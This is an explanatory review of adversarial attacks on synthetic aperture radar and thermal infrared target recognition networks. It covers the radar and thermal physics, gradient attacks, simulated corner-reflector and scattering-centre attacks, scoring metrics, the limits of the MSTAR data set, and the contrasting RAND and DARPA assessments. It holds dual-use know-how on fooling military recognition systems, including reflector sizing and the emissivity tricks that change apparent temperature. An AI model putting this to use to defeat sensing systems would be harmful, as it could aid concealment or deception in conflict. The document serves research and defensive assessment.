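# Adversarial examples against infrared and synthetic aperture radar target recognition

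## How radar and thermal recognition work, and how they can be attacked

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds or names objects of military interest, such as tanks, trucks and people, in sensor data. Current systems mostly use deep neural networks, which learn from labelled example images instead of following hand-written rules. These images can come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) or thermal infrared cameras, both of which work in the dark. SAR uses a radar on a moving platform and combines many echoes into one detailed image. It also works through cloud. Thermal infrared cameras record the heat radiation that comes from objects.

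An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained neural network gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers first showed this on ordinary images more than a decade ago, and have since misled networks with altered radar images, simulated radar reflectors and real thermal patches. They disagree about whether any of these attacks would work against a system in military use. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAIPAS* that radar is an attractive target because people find SAR images hard to read. The user therefore probably depends on software, and the attacker has less need to make the change look natural.

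### From pulse to picture

A SAR flies past a scene and looks out to one side. It sends thousands of microwave pulses and records the faint echo of each. Ager (2013), in *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging*, lists what the radar measures in an echo: its travel time, its strength and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. Travel time gives the distance, or range:

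range = cT / 2

Here c is the speed of light and T is the time for the round trip.

A radar can show two objects separately only if their echoes do not overlap. A plain pulse lasting a millionth of a second cannot separate objects less than 150 m apart in range. Radars avoid this limit with a chirp, a pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band of width B. After processing, the range resolution is c / 2B, where c is the speed of light, whatever the length of the pulse or the distance to the target. Lemeire and colleagues use a bandwidth of 591 MHz to match the field's standard data set, which gives a resolution of about 0.25 m.

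The direction along the flight path, called azimuth, is harder. At a frequency of 9.6 GHz the wavelength is 3.1 cm, and an antenna one metre long spreads its beam over more than 150 m of ground at a distance of 5 km. Everything inside the beam would blur together. A sharper beam needs a longer antenna, often several hundred metres long, as Doerry and Dickey, in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?*, point out. No aircraft can carry that, but an aircraft can fly that distance. The processor then treats the echoes from successive positions as if one enormous antenna had received them all at once, and uses their phases to line them up. This is the synthetic aperture. The azimuth resolution is

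λ / (2Δθ)

where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle, in radians, that the flight path spans as seen from the target. A resolution of 0.3 m at 9.6 GHz takes about 3 degrees, or some 260 m of flight at a range of 5 km.

The result is a complex image, in which every pixel has an amplitude and a phase. Recognition networks usually get only the amplitude, as a greyscale image of echo strength. The processing that produces the complex image is linear, so the complex image of two objects is close to the sum of their separate complex images. Researchers who simulate attacks rely heavily on this to add the computed echo of an imaginary reflector to a real image of a vehicle.

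### Vehicles in radar images

A tank in a SAR image looks little like a tank. Smooth surfaces reflect microwaves like mirrors, so they send the pulse away from the radar and appear dark unless they face it. Grass and trees scatter the pulse in all directions and appear grey. Where surfaces meet at right angles, the pulse bounces from one to the other and back to the radar, which makes a bright point. A point on an object that returns a strong echo is called a scattering centre, and at fine resolution a vehicle appears as a cluster of them.

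Some of the bright marks match no part of the vehicle. *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing* (Doerry, 2008) reproduces a real radar image of a column of M-47 tanks in which one tank appears to have three gun barrels. Two of them are echoes that bounced off the ground once or twice and so arrived late, which placed them 0.6 m and 1.1 m behind the true barrel.

The grain in a SAR image is called speckle. A single pixel of grassland covers many stalks and clods, and their echoes add together with more or less random phases, reinforcing one another in some pixels and cancelling in others. At 9.6 GHz, a shift of 8 mm in distance, a quarter of a wavelength, is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation, because the wave covers the extra distance twice. Two passes along slightly different paths therefore give different speckle over the same field, and any attack that depends on a fine pattern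 of pixel values has to work despite that change.

The vehicle blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a shadow in the radar image. Scattered sunlight brightens the shadows in a photograph, but a radar shadow contains only noise. Its outline still carries information about the height and shape of the object that cast it, and networks use that information.

All of this changes with the aspect angle, the direction from which the sensor views the object. This direction is given by the azimuth around the vehicle and the depression angle, measured down from the horizon. A small turn takes a pair of plates out of alignment, and one scattering centre fades while another appears. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how changes in depression angle affect the accuracy of unattacked networks on ATRNet-STAR, a recent public set of radar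 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Networks trained at a single depression angle scored 83–89% on held-out images from that angle. Across all the training sets in the study, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

### Why a small reflector looks bright

Engineers describe the strength of an echo by the target's radar cross-section, measured in square metres. This is the area over which the target intercepts the beam, multiplied by how strongly the target concentrates the returning energy toward the radar, so it can be far larger than the target itself.

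A corner reflector scores highly on the second count. It consists of metal plates at right angles, and in the common three-plate version (a trihedral) a pulse that bounces off all three plates leaves parallel to the direction it came from. For square plates of edge a, Doerry gives the peak radar cross-section as

σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

Seen along its axis of symmetry, the open corner fills a hexagon of area √3·a². A flat patch of area A that sends everything straight back concentrates the return by a factor of 4πA / λ², compared with spreading it evenly in all directions. Multiplying this factor by the area, with A = √3·a², gives the formula 12πa⁴ / λ². With a = 0.3 m at 9.6 GHz, the reflector intercepts 0.16 m² of the beam and concentrates the return about 2,000 times, giving a radar cross-section of 313 m². A metal sphere has a radar cross-section equal to the area of its disc, so it would need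 a radius of about 10 m to give as strong an echo.

The echo grows with the fourth power of the edge length, so doubling the edge multiplies the echo by 16. The 313 m² figure is a peak value. The return drops away from the axis, and for square plates the useful cone is only about 23 degrees. Triangular plates of the same edge give a wider cone, about 40 degrees, but a peak one ninth as strong. The formula also assumes empty space around the reflector. On real terrain, ground bounces like those in the three-barrelled tank example can add to the echo or cancel part of it.

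### Thermal images

A thermal camera needs no lamp and sends out no pulse. Every object radiates according to its temperature, and every object also reflects some of the radiation that falls on it from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the radiation leaving each square metre is roughly

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

The first term is the radiation the surface emits, and the second is the radiation it reflects. T is the temperature of the surface and Tₛ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. The emissivity ε, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the ratio of the surface's emission to that of an ideal radiator at the same temperature. Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴, not the radar cross-section, which has the same symbol.

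A thermal camera records only the total radiation that a surface emits and reflects, which it converts to an apparent temperature. For example, a surface at 27 °C in surroundings at 7 °C emits and reflects a total of 454 watts per square metre if its emissivity is 0.95, which is close to that of skin and most cloth. A camera calibrated for an ideal radiator then reads 26 °C. If the emissivity is 0.3, the total drops to 382 watts per square metre and the camera reads 13 °C, although the surface is still at 27 °C. An attacker can therefore change a thermal image by heating or cooling the surface, insulating it so that its outer face drifts toward air temperature, or altering its emissivity. Researchers have tried all of these on people and vehicles.

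The formula is only approximate for a real camera. It adds up radiation at all wavelengths, but a camera responds to one band, and the air between the object and the camera absorbs some radiation and emits some of its own. Many cameras also rescale the grey levels from frame to frame, so a network mostly receives the object's contrast with the background. On a warm evening, when the ground and a person's clothes reach similar temperatures, that contrast can nearly vanish even without an attack.

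Near-infrared cameras, unlike thermal cameras, record reflected light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, where objects at everyday temperatures emit almost nothing. The image shows how well each surface reflects light from the sun or, at night, from a lamp beside the camera. A material that misleads a near-infrared camera may therefore have no effect on a thermal one.

### Classifiers and detectors

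Recognition networks are either classifiers or detectors. A classifier takes a small image containing a single object and scores each class it was trained on, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A detector takes a whole scene and produces boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes whose confidence is below some threshold. Systems often use a detector to crop out candidate objects and then a classifier to label them.

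Fooling a classifier changes an object's label, but the object is still in the image and someone may still look at it. Fooling a detector can remove the object from the list of detections or fill the list with false alarms. Most of the SAR attack literature concerns classifiers, while the work on thermal patches mainly concerns detectors, so a success in one field does not carry over to the other.

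### How an attacker computes a change

During training, a loss function measures how wrong a network is about each example, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Write x for the image, y for its true label, f for the network, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

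L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than b

The bound b keeps the change small. Without it the problem is trivial, since anyone can defeat a classifier by replacing the picture.

A toy network classifies four-pixel images as "tank" or "truck". It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank".

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Change | New brightness |
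|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −2 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

The original total is 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4. The usual formula for converting a total s to a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), gives 60% for "tank", the correct label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.51. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens, is (−0.8, +1.2, −0.4, +0.8). The attacker uses only the signs and changes every pixel by the full 0.1 allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. The new total is 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.4. The probability of "tank" falls to 40%, the loss rises to 0.91, and the label changes to "truck".

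A change of 0.1 is noticeable, but real images have many more pixels, so each pixel can change by less. Suppose an image has 128 × 128 pixels and every weight has a size of 0.01. Moving each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the total by about 1.6, because all 16,384 effects add up. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.013, because its effects mostly cancel. This is why a network can cope well with noise and still fail against a deliberate change. Real networks are more complex than a simple sum, so attackers usually change the image in many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

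An attacker needs the network's internals to compute a gradient, and researchers call an attack that uses them a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and often develops the change to the input on their own model, called a surrogate, hoping it transfers to the real network.

An attacker on the ground has to make physical choices, such as where to place a reflector and which way to face it, because they cannot set pixel values. The attack is limited by the number and size of the objects rather than by a bound on each pixel. Lemeire and colleagues still aim to raise the loss, but they average it over many viewing directions because the owner of a parked vehicle rarely knows where the radar will pass.

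### Three levels of test

A digital attack changes the pixels after the sensor has recorded the image. It is the easiest attack to test but the least realistic on a battlefield, because it assumes the attacker can access the data between the sensor and the network. A physical attack places a real object in the scene for the sensor to record. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) explains why successful digital attacks seldom transfer directly to physical scenes. Digital changes tend to be faint and spread across the whole image, so a camera may not capture them, and distance, angle and lighting distort what it does capture.

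A simulated physical attack falls between the two. Researchers define the change as a real object, such as a reflector of a given size, and use a model of the sensor to compute its effect on the image. Unlike free pixel editing, this rules out changes that no object could cause, but the test's value depends on what the model includes. Lemeire and colleagues simulate a reflector's echo bounce by bounce, but they leave out echoes that pass between the reflector and the vehicle, and they do not model one object hiding another from the radar.

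Many SAR papers call an attack "physical" when it was tested only on a computer, so their titles and abstracts are a poor guide to how it was tested. Lemeire and colleagues state that no one has yet demonstrated a physical attack on a SAR system, even though the literature uses the term. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, call attacks built on scattering models "pseudo-physical" because they apply the model to a finished image and skip the imaging process. Thermal researchers have gone further and tested physical patches in front of real cameras.

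### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure of an attack on a classifier is the fooling rate, the share of originally correct classifications that become wrong under attack. If a network classifies 990 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 396 of those, the fooling rate is 396 / 990, or 40%. The ten original errors are excluded because the attack did not cause them. The fooling rate does not reflect how serious the new errors are. Labeling a T-72 tank as a T-62, another tank, counts as much as labeling it as a bulldozer, though the first mistake might change nothing for the people using the system.

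Fooling rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Digital attacks can share a bound on pixel changes, but simulated physical attacks differ in which changes they allow and how they render them. Lemeire and colleagues warn that a study can get a very high fooling rate by giving up realism.

Average precision scores a detector on both missed objects and false alarms. To compute it, the detector's boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, recall is the share of real objects found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its mean over classes is written mAP. Suppose a scene holds two people and a detector gives three boxes, a correct one at 0.9 confidence, a false alarm at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6. Precision is 1 when the detector finds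 the first person and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is 0.83. If a patch hides the first person, the false alarm ranks first, the remaining person ranks second, and average precision falls to 0.25. That is a 70% drop from hiding half the people, so a drop in average precision doesn't measure the share of people that a patch hides.

Many detection papers instead report an attack success rate, often the share of frames in which no box on the target passes the confidence threshold. Both the definition and the threshold vary between papers. Raising the threshold makes any patch look more effective, because the detector discards more boxes even without the patch.

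### MSTAR and its limits

Most SAR attack studies use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a data set commissioned in the 1990s by two US military research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes images of 128 × 128 pixels with a resolution of one foot, showing each vehicle from all sides at one-degree steps. The ten classes include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Modern networks score about 99% on the standard test, which uses images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing.

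That figure overstates their ability. The images of any one class all show the same physical scene, so the ground around a vehicle in the test images matches the ground around it in training. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every image, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The grass therefore contains information about the class, but a network given the whole image may not use it, since the vehicle without its surroundings was enough for 98.5% accuracy.

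In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each region contributed to a network's score, based on how the score changed as regions were added or removed. Across eight networks, the background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. In the network that relied most on the background, the vehicle itself accounted for 27%.

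Radar recognition networks can lose most of their accuracy on new terrain. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new scenes. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy to just 30.8%.

A bright spot on the grass beside a vehicle may fool an MSTAR network partly because the network has memorised the grass, and it might have less effect on one trained on varied terrain. But an attacker has little to do against a fielded network that already fails on unfamiliar ground. A fooling rate on MSTAR doesn't show how well the attack would work on a network trained on varied terrain, or whether a fielded network would need to be attacked at all.

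MSTAR also differs from operational imagery in other ways. Every vehicle is already near the centre of its image, so the data set doesn't test whether a system could find it. Images from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so a random split into training and test images, which Lemeire and colleagues use, puts near-copies in both sets. Brightness is on an arbitrary scale, so a reflector's radar cross-section of 313 m² can't be converted into a pixel value. Lemeire and colleagues had to choose a value, and set the peak of a 0.3 m reflector at half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. Researchers still use MSTAR because they lack a replacement. Armed forces keep much of their imagery secret, and the other public data sets that Lemeire and colleagues considered do not show one scene repeatedly from many angles.

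## Three views of how much the threat matters

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that an attacker can fool a recognition network in a laboratory, and that nobody has publicly done so to a military system in operation. They draw different conclusions. Many researchers who design attacks think the weakness is real and that attacks are moving toward physical use. RAND, a US policy research institute, concluded in 2022 that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than the academic literature implies. DARPA said in 2025 that the risk is largely unknown.

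### Attack researchers: a real weakness, moving toward physical use

One argument for worry is that users depend on software to read radar images, and will probably depend on it more as the number of images grows. Lemeire and colleagues report that by June 2025 the companies ICEYE and Capella Space were operating 48 and seven radar satellites, respectively. They also consider adversarial attacks strategically attractive because such attacks are stealthier than missiles or directed-energy weapons and less likely to escalate into physical conflict.

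They also point out that the attacks being studied are becoming more realistic. The first SAR attacks were digital, and later ones used simulated objects in the scene. Lemeire and colleagues consider the later kind more worrying because the attacker only has to reach the ground near the target. Earlier simulated attacks assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be and could turn every reflector to face it. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and still got a fooling rate of 69.1% with four simulated reflectors, against a network whose internals the attacker knew.

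In the newest work, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) make stronger claims about physical use. They criticise earlier attacks on SAR detectors for neglecting the limits of physical equipment, and limit the energy of their patch to make it less noticeable. They see "strong potential for physical realization" because the patch resembles electronic jamming, in which a transmitter sends misleading signals to the radar. That resemblance is weaker evidence than a trial with a transmitter and a radar.

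Papers on countermeasures also describe high stakes. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes an efficient and hardened SAR recognition network, warns of severe consequences if attacks succeed during defence missions. But it measures robustness by accuracy against projected gradient descent, a standard digital attack, so it does not test the threat from objects on the ground.

Attack researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a person can see the change. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) says that because SAR images contain sparse information, an effective attack often needs stronger and more visible changes than it would in a photograph, which severely undermines its stealth. Lemeire and colleagues think visibility matters less in SAR. Their argument is convincing for an image that only a network processes, but weaker if a trained analyst checks the image or a simple program searches it for unusual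 bright spots.

### RAND: less risk than the literature implies

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined what an enemy could do with these methods in practice. They imagined a near-future operation in which the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with visible-light cameras, SAR and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small share of the data, so software screens all three feeds, combines its findings and passes any detections to people for review. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset but has no access to the US network, so it must change the asset, its surroundings or the signals it sends.

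Such an attack takes a lot of knowledge. The enemy needs a copy of the US network or a good surrogate, and to build a surrogate it must collect and label its own training data. It then has to make the attack work without knowing the sensor's distance or angle. When the RAND team put printed patches on a vehicle and filmed it from a drone, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet.

An attack may also work only briefly. Once defenders discover it, they can retrain the network on examples of it, as the team did successfully with simulated corner reflectors. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when both sides kept defeating each other's equipment and the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. But defenders may not discover the attack, because in the imagined operation people review only what the software detects, so they never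 see a successfully hidden asset. The team concedes that defenders are at a disadvantage here and recommends support staff who watch for patterns of failure.

RAND's most general point is that an enemy has better options. A suitable transmitter could place noise or false objects in a radar image and fool people as well as software. An enemy with that ability would have no reason to limit itself to a subtle signal that fools only a network. The same objection applies to the jamming-like patch that Zhang, Qin and Wang proposed four years later. They could reply that a low-energy signal attracts less attention, which would matter if the other side responds to obvious jamming by sending a different sensor.

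RAND's figures comparing an adversarial attack with simple tricks come from voice recordings. The attack reduced a speaker-identification network's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison favours the simple tricks, because the team had computed the adversarial change to fool a different kind of network, one that transcribes speech. It is also of little use for judging attacks on radar or thermal images, where the simple alternatives are different.

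The team reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce some, and suspected that researchers had cherry-picked some results. For SAR, the team concluded that, apart from digital attacks, recognition software does not appear to add a weakness that an enemy would exploit in operations.

That conclusion covers only attacks that hide something. Zhang and colleagues left out decoys that cause false alarms, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. This is a large omission, because in their own scenario people must review every detection. Many false detections would use up the reviewers' time and might eventually force them to ignore the software. The team objects that corner reflectors make a place conspicuous and invite a second look, but an enemy could want exactly that if there is nothing there to find. Zhang and colleagues do suggest one answer in a note,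 which is that each wave of decoys would give the defenders new examples for retraining.

The study also leaves out attacks delivered through a hacked network. Zhang and colleagues describe digital changes as a large attack surface, but reason that an intruder who had got that far could do more destructive things. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, put more weight on this route in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They cite the RAND study when they warn that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but argue that for an intruder with network access, a cyberattack on the AI parts of a system is often more practical than a mathematically computed adversarial input. The intruder could slow the system down, fill its output with false alarms or quietly lower its accuracy. Smith and Ingram discuss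 AI systems in general, so their argument doesn't establish how exposed any radar or thermal system is. It does mean that a military fairly safe from reflectors on the ground could still be vulnerable through its own computers.

RAND did not examine thermal infrared, although researchers have tested physical attacks there and not in SAR. Its view of SAR is also dated. Zhang and colleagues noted that successful academic attacks on MSTAR networks had so far been digital only. Lemeire and colleagues cite seven simulated physical attacks as the move beyond digital ones, and six of those date from 2023 or later. These attacks address some of the obstacles RAND described, but they don't refute its view because none involved a real radar. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the risk could change, and they advised the US Department of Defense to follow the research, protect its training data and network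 parameters, and combine several sensors.

### DARPA: the risk is largely unknown

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) accepts that researchers have tricked AI systems in several ways, but says that most of these demonstrations took place in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the network's internals. The results therefore do not necessarily show how well the attacks would work in military operations. The agency's programme page, *SABER*, goes further and describes the attacks as "theoretical", says that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and concludes that the risks "remain largely unknown". SABER is DARPA's programme to build a team that attacks US military AI systems to find their weaknesses.

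DARPA's position that the risk is unknown supports neither of the other two views, because the risk could turn out to be large or small. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, criticised the academic evidence in a presentation to prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). He told them that most earlier academic work ignores both physically realisable attacks and the full system around the network. His slides mark eight points at which an opponent could interfere. These range from changing the scene, so that the network later learns from corrupted data, to degrading the feed that reaches a network already in use.

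DARPA's concern about an opponent who uses several methods together also makes RAND's reassurance look less secure. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an adversarial attack would beat simpler methods, but an attack too weak to hide a vehicle by itself might succeed if jamming has already degraded the image. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that attention had been "overly focused on the model" and listed sensors, data links and the operating environment as further weak points. He gave no evidence that a combined attack works, but argued that nobody has a way to measure the danger.

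DARPA's statement is limited evidence about radar and thermal recognition. It covers AI on the battlefield in general, and the programme's two planned exercises concern a ground vehicle and a drone that steer themselves. Bastian's slides do include an attack on an infrared target recognition system, with a target, camouflage and a decoy, but label it notional. DARPA was also seeking bids for a programme to close the gap it described, which gave it a reason to emphasise that gap. Still, DARPA's central claim agrees with what Lemeire and colleagues, who have no stake in SABER, say about SAR.

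The assessment had not changed by early 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, and repeated the agency's warning that the risks remain unknown. It included no test results. Some results may never become public, because part of the programme is classified under Bastian's plan.

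### The questions that divide them

A basic dispute about radar is whether physical objects can reproduce changes made to an image's pixels. Attack researchers expect better physical models to make this possible, while Zhang and colleagues found a lack of practical methods for affecting the sensor. A change that looks reasonable in the image can be impossible to produce on the ground. For example, Lemeire and colleagues cite an earlier attack that placed bright points in a vehicle's shadow, where an object might receive no radar pulse to reflect.

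Thermal patches have already moved from simulation to real cameras, so for them the question is whether they still work at a distance and in changing weather. RAND's drone trial gives reason to doubt that they work at a distance, because a pattern can work only while the camera can resolve it, though the trial used visible-light patches. A thermal patch also has to keep its contrast while sun, wind and rain change the temperature of everything around it.

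How much an attacker must know is less clear than RAND's summary suggests. In one of the team's experiments, a small network classified ordinary photographs with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced this to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. The team considered the latter result enough to disrupt operations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data set may have been so uniform that the attacker's surrogate network closely resembled the real one. The attack was also purely digital.

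The parties also disagree about how far to trust defences and second sensors. Zhang and colleagues note that a printed patch which fools a camera would not fool a radar, so combining the two should expose it. They also warn that several sensors can fail at once. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. By their account, two of the car's three sensor systems had failed to detect her correctly, so a simple majority vote between them would also have failed.

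Finally, ordinary deception may work better. If netting, a dummy vehicle or plain jamming misleads both people and software, a military has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern unless the pattern is cheaper, harder to notice or useful in combination with the older methods. RAND doubts that adversarial patterns would be cheaper for most attacks that hide objects, and DARPA regards combining them with older methods as largely unexplored.

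## Altered SAR images: what attacks on pixels show

Attacks on pixels have worked very well against SAR classifiers since researchers first tried them around 2020, so it matters whether a real object could reproduce them.

### Methods borrowed from photographs

The first researchers took attack programs written for photographs and ran them on SAR classifiers almost unchanged, which was easy because photograph and SAR classifiers both take a grid of pixel values. Three of the borrowed methods appear in most later papers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the single step shown in the tank-and-truck example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

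*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes how this early work developed. Once researchers had confirmed that the borrowed methods worked, they began adapting them to radar, for example by training a second network to produce the changes quickly enough for real-time use. In 2021 Dang and colleagues made the first attempt to build the change from a model of radar scattering, and fooled a simple two-class classifier 42% of the time. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 attacks on SAR images from this period. Thirteen used MSTAR, and eleven gave the attacker full knowledge of the network in at least some tests. Only three considered how a real object might produce the change, all for a stationary target in a single image.

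Very small changes to pixel values can make a SAR classifier fail. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, attacked a classifier on 500 MSTAR images and report 90% accuracy before the attack. PGD lowered this to 44% when it could change each pixel by up to 0.001, to 7% at 0.002 and to zero at 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.005 is little more than one step on the 256-level grey scale of an ordinary image file. The accuracies under attack all match whole numbers of images out of 495, which is 99% of 500, so the 90% may be a misprint for 99%. Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, combined several ways of transforming the image during the attack and reduced average accuracy to 8.96% in tests on MSTAR and a second radar data set, MiniSAR.

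Networks differ widely in how well they resist these attacks. Peng and colleagues attacked eight of them on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. PGD, limited to about 1.3 grey levels per pixel, fooled MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 every time but VGG11 only 17.2% of the time. At a similar limit, it fooled AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, on 5.3% of images. This may partly be because AConvNet takes images of 88 × 88 pixels, while the other seven take 224 × 224, which gives the attacker more than six times as many pixels to change. But image size doesn't explain why VGG11, which also takes the larger images, resisted so much better than MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. AConvNet was still vulnerable to larger changes, and a limit of four grey levels cut its accuracy from 98.1% to 41.9%. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high MSTAR score how easily someone could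 fool the network.

### Darkness, speckle and missing phase

Most of a SAR image is dark and contains little detail, so a change that would be hard to see among the colours and textures of a photograph can stand out. Su and colleagues found that making the changes less noticeable weakened the attack. When they also required the altered image to resemble the original, accuracy under attack rose from 8.96% to 28.81%. They measured resemblance with LPIPS, which compares the features that a vision network finds in two images and gives zero for identical ones. Their compromise between attack strength and resemblance scored 0.407. They also tested whether an object detector could find the changes, which was sensible because a program may inspect a SAR image before any person does.

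Speckle can help an attacker, because a faint pattern is hard to see among the grain. But users of SAR images often smooth them to reduce speckle, which averages away any pattern that changes from one pixel to the next. When Peng and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter, which blends each pixel with its neighbours, to images altered by C&W, the fooling rate fell from 99.8% to 0.2%. C&W is the most affected because it makes the smallest change that works, so any weakening of that change can make the attack fail. Even without a filter, new speckle on the next pass can disrupt the pattern.

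Attackers usually alter only the amplitudes that the network receives, but predicting the effect of a real object also requires phase. Suppose a pixel of a vehicle has an amplitude of 1 and an added object's echo in that pixel has an amplitude of 0.5. Adding the amplitudes gives 1.5, which is correct only if the two echoes arrive in step. If they arrive exactly out of step, the new amplitude is 0.5, and the pixel becomes darker.

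### Limiting the change to scattering centres

Peng and colleagues tried to make the altered pixels look like something a radar could have recorded. Their Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA) adds one, two or three artificial scattering centres to an image and cannot alter pixels individually. Lemeire and colleagues list it under both digital and simulated physical attacks, which is fair because the scattering model describes objects but the attack changes a finished image.

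The attack relies on the attributed scattering centre model, which radar engineers developed in the 1990s. At high frequencies, the echo of a complicated object is close to the sum of echoes from a few separate points and edges. The model describes each of them with seven numbers. At frequency f and aspect angle φ, its echo is

E = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfL sin(φ − φ₀)/c) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

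Here f₀ is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light, j is the square root of −1 and sinc u means (sin u)/u. The amplitude A sets the strength of the echo. The position (x, y) appears in the first exponential because an echo from farther away arrives later, and its phase lags by an amount that grows with frequency. The length L and orientation φ₀ describe an edge or a long surface, which returns a strong echo only when the radar views it at nearly a right angle. The longer it is, the narrower the range of angles at which it does so. The exponent α depends on the scatterer's shape, and it is 1 for a corner reflector and 0 for a sphere. The parameter γ describes how the echo of a point-like scatterer changes with angle.

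The program calculates E across the radar's frequency band and range of viewing angles, then converts the result into an image with a Fourier transform. A point-like scatterer appears as a bright spot with faint side lobes. The attacker now chooses at most 21 numbers, seven for each of three scatterers, instead of the values of all 7,744 pixels in an 88 × 88 image.

For each image, SMGAA starts from 100 random sets of scatterers and adjusts them over up to 90 rounds, mostly in the direction that raises the network's loss. Some steps are random, because a search that accepts only improvements tends to get stuck. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. The search stops early if the network's confidence in the true label drops below 10%.

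A single scatterer fooled the eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, with rates from 39.5% for MobileNetV2 to 67.3% for AlexNet. Two scatterers raised the average to 77.1% and three to 87.2%. Brignac and colleagues later found SMGAA somewhat weaker against their own classifier, whose accuracy was 54% with one scatterer, 32% with two and 28% with three. The attack also withstood ordinary image processing better than most digital attacks did. The table gives Peng and colleagues' average fooling rates, in per cent, before and after they disturbed the altered images. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

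| Attack | Undisturbed | Random noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.8 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| PGD | 49.1 | 42.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| SMGAA, two scatterers | 77.1 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 83.5 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 74.2 |

The last row weakens the result as evidence of physical realism. The speckle-variant attack, an earlier digital method from the same group, spreads its changes over smooth patches and uses no scattering model, yet it survived both filters better than SMGAA did. Surviving a filter therefore shows that a change is coarse, but not that a physical object could produce it.

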